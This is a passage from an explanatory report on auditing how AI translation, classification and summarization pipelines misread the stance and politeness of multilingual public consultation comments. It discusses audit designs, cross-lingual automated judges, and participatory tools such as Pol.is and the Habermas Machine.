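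Analysts can also estimate the uncertainty by simulation instead of using the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes drawing new samples of the data and new error rates 10,000 times, applying the correction each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Both methods assume that the error rates are the same for all comments and that the human coding is correct. But native speakers can disagree about whether a polite sentence is a refusal, as annotators did in several of the experiments above, and neither method includes that disagreement in the margin of error.

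### Designing an audit

The correction shows how far a tally is off, but not which step caused the error. Auditors can identify the step by comparing what readers understand before and after each one.

First, two native speakers of each language independently code a random sample of the original comments, with the question and the proposal in front of them. They need an "unclear" label so that they aren't forced to guess, and they shouldn't see the software's answer before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that displayed the software's verdict, and acknowledges that this may have drawn the human labels towards it.

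Other people then code the translations without seeing the originals. They should resemble the people who will use the results, such as council staff who read only English. Suppose native speakers find 40 supporters in 100 original comments, readers of the translations find 47, and the final tally has 50. The steps after translation added three supporters. The other seven may come from the translation, or from English readers being readier than the native speakers to count a comment as support. To check, a few bilingual coders should read translations of comments they haven't seen in the original. If they also find about 47, the translation is the likelier cause.

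The comparison has to be made comment by comment, because opposite errors can cancel out in the totals. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judging model made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

A summary doesn't contain individual comments, so coders can't compare it in this way. An organiser can instead give it to people who have read nothing else and ask how many residents out of 100 they think were for, against or undecided in each language group, and how strongly. If native speakers who read the original comments found that 50 in 100 residents were opposed, and readers of the summary guess 20, the summary has misled its readers, even if every sentence is defensible.

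#### Matched statements

Real comments can't show whether a difference between languages comes from the pipeline, because the groups may hold different views. Matched statements rule out that explanation because native speakers of each language write comments to the same briefs. The intended views are identical, so any difference in the results must come from the writing or the pipeline. The table shows four constructed briefs.

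| Brief for the writer | Stance | Stance strength | Certainty about the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| You reject the plan completely. Tell the mayor politely. | Against | Strong | Not specified |
| You like the plan, but deliveries may be a little difficult. | For | Mild | Low |
| The plan might ruin your shop. You aren't sure, but you want it stopped. | Against | Strong | Low |
| You are certain that the plan would help a little. | For | Mild | High |

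The first two briefs might both lead a Japanese writer to "It may be a little difficult", so they test for both missed and falsely detected refusals. Writers should work from the brief in their own language, because translating an English comment would carry over English habits of phrasing. A second native speaker should check that each comment conveys the intended view. Invented comments are usually tidier than real ones, so the results are better for comparing languages than for estimating *f* and *g* in an actual consultation.

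An audit also has to separate the effect of wording from the model's ordinary inconsistency. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from an English-language forum. When the researchers repeated the same question, the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits to the story changed 7.5% of the verdicts, while retelling it from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Without the repeated runs, the researchers might have attributed changes to the trivial edits that would have happened anyway.

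The results also depended on how the instructions set out the task. Two versions of the instructions, which differed, for example, in whether the verdict or the explanation came first, led to the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. The models are from 2025 or earlier and the task isn't stance detection, but an organiser should still audit the pipeline with the exact instructions used in the consultation.

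#### Separate scores

Each comparison should produce three scores. The stance score is the share of comments that changed sides in each direction. The strength score is the average movement towards or away from the middle of the scale, calculated only for comments that stayed on the same side. The certainty score shows whether readers find the author more or less sure than before.

A single accuracy score would hide the differences between kinds of error. The pipeline in the example misread 20 of the 100 comments in language B, so its accuracy there is 80%. It would also score 80% if it had recorded 20 strong opponents as mild ones and reversed no one's position, but the tally would then be correct.

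### Why an English hedge list does not transfer

Counting hedges looks like a cheap way to score certainty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this for the explanations that their models gave:

*net stance = (boosters − hedges) ÷ number of words × 100*

Despite its name, this score measures expressed certainty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's hedges include "seems", "might", "perhaps" and "probably", and their boosters include "clearly" and "definitely". The program ignores a hedge or booster if a negation such as "not" occurs within the three words before it, and it skips texts of fewer than 20 words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left "reasonable" off the hedge list after checking 200 uses of it and two similar words, because none of those uses expressed doubt. They warn that such choices may not suit other subjects.

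Even in English, the list would cause problems in a consultation. The program ignores capital letters, so it would count "The trial in May was a disaster" as hedged. Many comments would also be too short to score.

The method itself stops working in other languages. Turkish often expresses possibility with a suffix, which a translated list of separate words wouldn't find. In the constructed comment *Bu plan işimizi zorlaştırabilir*, "This plan may make our work harder", the hedge is the verb ending *-abilir*. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that uses spaces to count words could treat a whole sentence as one word. Japanese negation also comes at the end of the verb, as in *hantai shimasen*, "I do not oppose it", so a search for negation before the word would miss it.

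Linguists could write a separate word list and rules for each language, but the scores still wouldn't be comparable across languages. A score of −3 might indicate unusual tentativeness in one language and ordinary courtesy in another. It would be safer to use each list only to compare texts in the same language, and to have native speakers check how its words function.

### What automated judges can do across languages

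Language models could do some of the audit's reading, since they can compare two texts without a word list. The best test of how well this works across languages is *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, by Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026). They wanted a judge that could check texts in a new language without human-labelled examples in that language.

The researchers had a model write a list of specific questions, for example about accuracy and attribution, instead of asking it directly whether a text was faithful to its source. The model scored every text on each question from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained a small program on English examples to turn these scores into a verdict, and used the same program for the other languages.

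The researchers tested the method on two sets of non-English texts: answers based on supplied evidence, in four languages, and news summaries, in eight. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful texts that the judge accepted and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejected. Guessing scores 50%. With the largest Qwen model, the method averaged 81.6% on the answers and 74.9% on the summaries. Asking the same model directly for a verdict averaged 76.7% and 70.1%.

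The averages hide large differences between languages. On the summaries, the judge scored 85.5% in Spanish and 64.7% in Amharic. In Burmese, simply asking for a verdict worked better (70.2%) than the new method (67.7%).

These differences matter if an organiser plans to correct the judge's results, because the correction divides by 1 − *f* − *g*. This equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, or 0.71 for Spanish and 0.29 for Amharic. Dividing by 0.71 multiplies any error in the other figures by 1.4, while dividing by 0.29 multiplies it by 3.4. The correction would therefore be least certain for speakers of the language in which the judge is least accurate.

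Sheth and colleagues tested whether texts were faithful to their sources, not whether they kept the strength of an opinion. Their method assumes that the same criteria apply in every language. They warn that this may not be true of culturally specific judgments or norms of style, and their warning applies to politeness.

*JuICE* (2026) addresses tone more directly, although it tests stories, ideas and advice written by models rather than summaries of opinions. Forty-four native speakers marked errors of fact, tone and register in 1,050 such texts for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The best automated judge scored 0.51 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. No automated judge found more than 48% of the errors that the speakers had marked.

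An automated judge could therefore help an organiser choose which comments to send to native speakers first, such as those whose strength seems to have changed most. But a pass from the judge is weak evidence that a comment's tone survived, so native speakers should also read some of the comments that passed.

### Working in the original language first

A pipeline can classify or summarize comments in their original language and translate only the result. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the most relevant evidence in favour of this approach. It tests whether models can tell from a speech how a member of the European Parliament voted, which is a good test of stance because the votes are on record. GPT-4o was right 84.2% of the time when it read the speeches in their original languages, but only 75.8% to 78.1% of the time when it read translations.

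All three translation systems obscured opposition more than support. The score for identifying votes in favour fell from 85.0 to between 78.7 and 80.1, while the score for votes against fell from 83.4 to between 72.0 and 75.4. The original language may also have helped identify votes by revealing where a member came from, which would be a clue to the vote but not to the meaning of the speech.

Other tests are less favourable. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), models sorted comments on Luxembourgish news by their attitudes to the country's languages. DeepSeek did best with the original Luxembourgish, but the other models did slightly better with translations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from translation. A Llama model judged 17.9% of claims correctly in Romanian and 50.5% after translation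 into English, compared with 80% of claims originally in English.

A model that can check facts in a language may still miss a polite refusal, and one that reads Romanian badly will lose stance along with everything else. An organiser could run the matched statements through both versions of the pipeline and choose the better version for each language. The drawback is that someone has to check instructions and summaries in every language, and the organiser must still combine and translate the summaries at the end.

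### Quoting the original comments

A quotation keeps the writer's own hedges and force, and it gives the reader something to check the summary against. *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article in the Singaporean civil service journal ETHOS, argues that nobody can test a summarizer in advance for every use, so officials need tools for checking each summary as they read it. It suggests grouping the material that a summary left out, so that an official can skim it and notice, for example, a pattern of problems among carers. The article reports no measurements, so the idea still needs testing.

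A writer or model that picks the most vivid quotations will make a group look angrier than it is, and one that picks the most constructive will make it look less angry. Drawing quotations at random from comments with the same stance and strength would avoid this. Quotations also need translating, so a multilingual report should print the original beside the English. In a small town, a distinctive sentence may identify its author even without a name.

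### Asking people for their stance

The most direct fix for errors in a tally is to have people state their stance, as the Esch members did, instead of inferring it from text. People can mark on a form whether they are for the proposal, against it or neither, and how strongly, then explain why in a comment. The Japanese resident can then write her polite sentence and tick "strongly against", so she is counted as an opponent even if software misreads her comment.

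These answers would also make the audit cheaper. If every comment comes with its author's stance, the organiser can calculate *f* and *g* for each language without paying anyone to code a sample for stance, and can see which comments were misread.

The answers aren't perfectly comparable, because people use scales differently and some may overstate how strongly they feel so that their view counts for more. A tick box also has no room for "yes, if deliveries can continue", so the form needs a place for conditions. Still, an organiser can easily add two short questions to almost any consultation that hasn't started, though they can't help with comments people have already sent.

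### Voting on statements

On platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh, participants write short statements and vote on those of others. Software then groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree. Because the grouping depends on votes, the way a person phrases their own statements does not affect which group the software puts them in.

In a multilingual consultation, a translation error can do more damage in a statement that everyone votes on than in a single comment. Suppose the Japanese resident's sentence becomes such a statement. Japanese readers who take it as a refusal will agree if they oppose the plan. English readers see "It may be a little difficult", which many supporters of the plan could also agree with. The platform would then report common ground between people who had voted on different propositions.

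*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders tried to prevent such problems. The organisers held separate dialogues in Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic, then a joint one. While developing the software, they asked native speakers to compare sets of collective statements, without telling them how each set was produced, and to choose the set that best reflected the originals in content, culture and language. Native speakers also reviewed the final statements in three languages for consistency.

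The organisers told participants that they were using Google Translate and asked them to write clearly and concisely. This probably reduced errors, but it may also have led people to leave out their usual courtesies and qualifications. Voting takes effort, so people who vote on many statements may differ from those who write one comment and leave. An ordinary agree-or-disagree vote also doesn't show how strongly people agree or disagree.

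### Letting participants correct the summary

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024, goes further by letting people revise the summary itself. It is designed to find common ground in a small group. Each participant writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Participants then criticise the winning statement, the system writes new versions in response, and the participants choose between the old statement and the best new one.

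In experiments in the United Kingdom, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and they preferred the statements revised after criticism to the first versions. The first versions weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. This extra weight might be welcome in a negotiation, but it would be an error in a report on how many people hold each view.

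Approval is also a poor measure of accuracy. Everyone in a group might endorse "The street should work for all who use it", even if half want cars removed and half want them kept. A statement of common ground therefore can't replace a count of the people on each side. The groups had no more than five members, and larger ones may produce even blander statements.

Using the system in several languages would add another risk, because its election uses predicted votes. If the second model predicts the preferences of people who write in Turkish less accurately than those of other participants, they will have less influence on the winning statement, even though the system counts every predicted ranking equally. Their later criticisms can correct this only if the system interprets them accurately.

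For an ordinary consultation, a simpler and perhaps more useful check is for the organiser to tell the Japanese resident, in Japanese, how the report counts her: "We have recorded you as a supporter with practical concerns. Is that right?" She would see the mistake at once, whereas a back-translation would show her only her own polite sentence.

This check requires contact details and a second round, and some people won't reply. If only half of the ten opponents in language B who were recorded as supporters answered, reported support in that group would fall from 50% to 45%, still five points too high. The organiser would have to compare response rates between the languages. People who hesitate to contradict an official in their first comment may also hesitate to tell the official the record is wrong, so the question should make "No" as easy to choose as "Yes".
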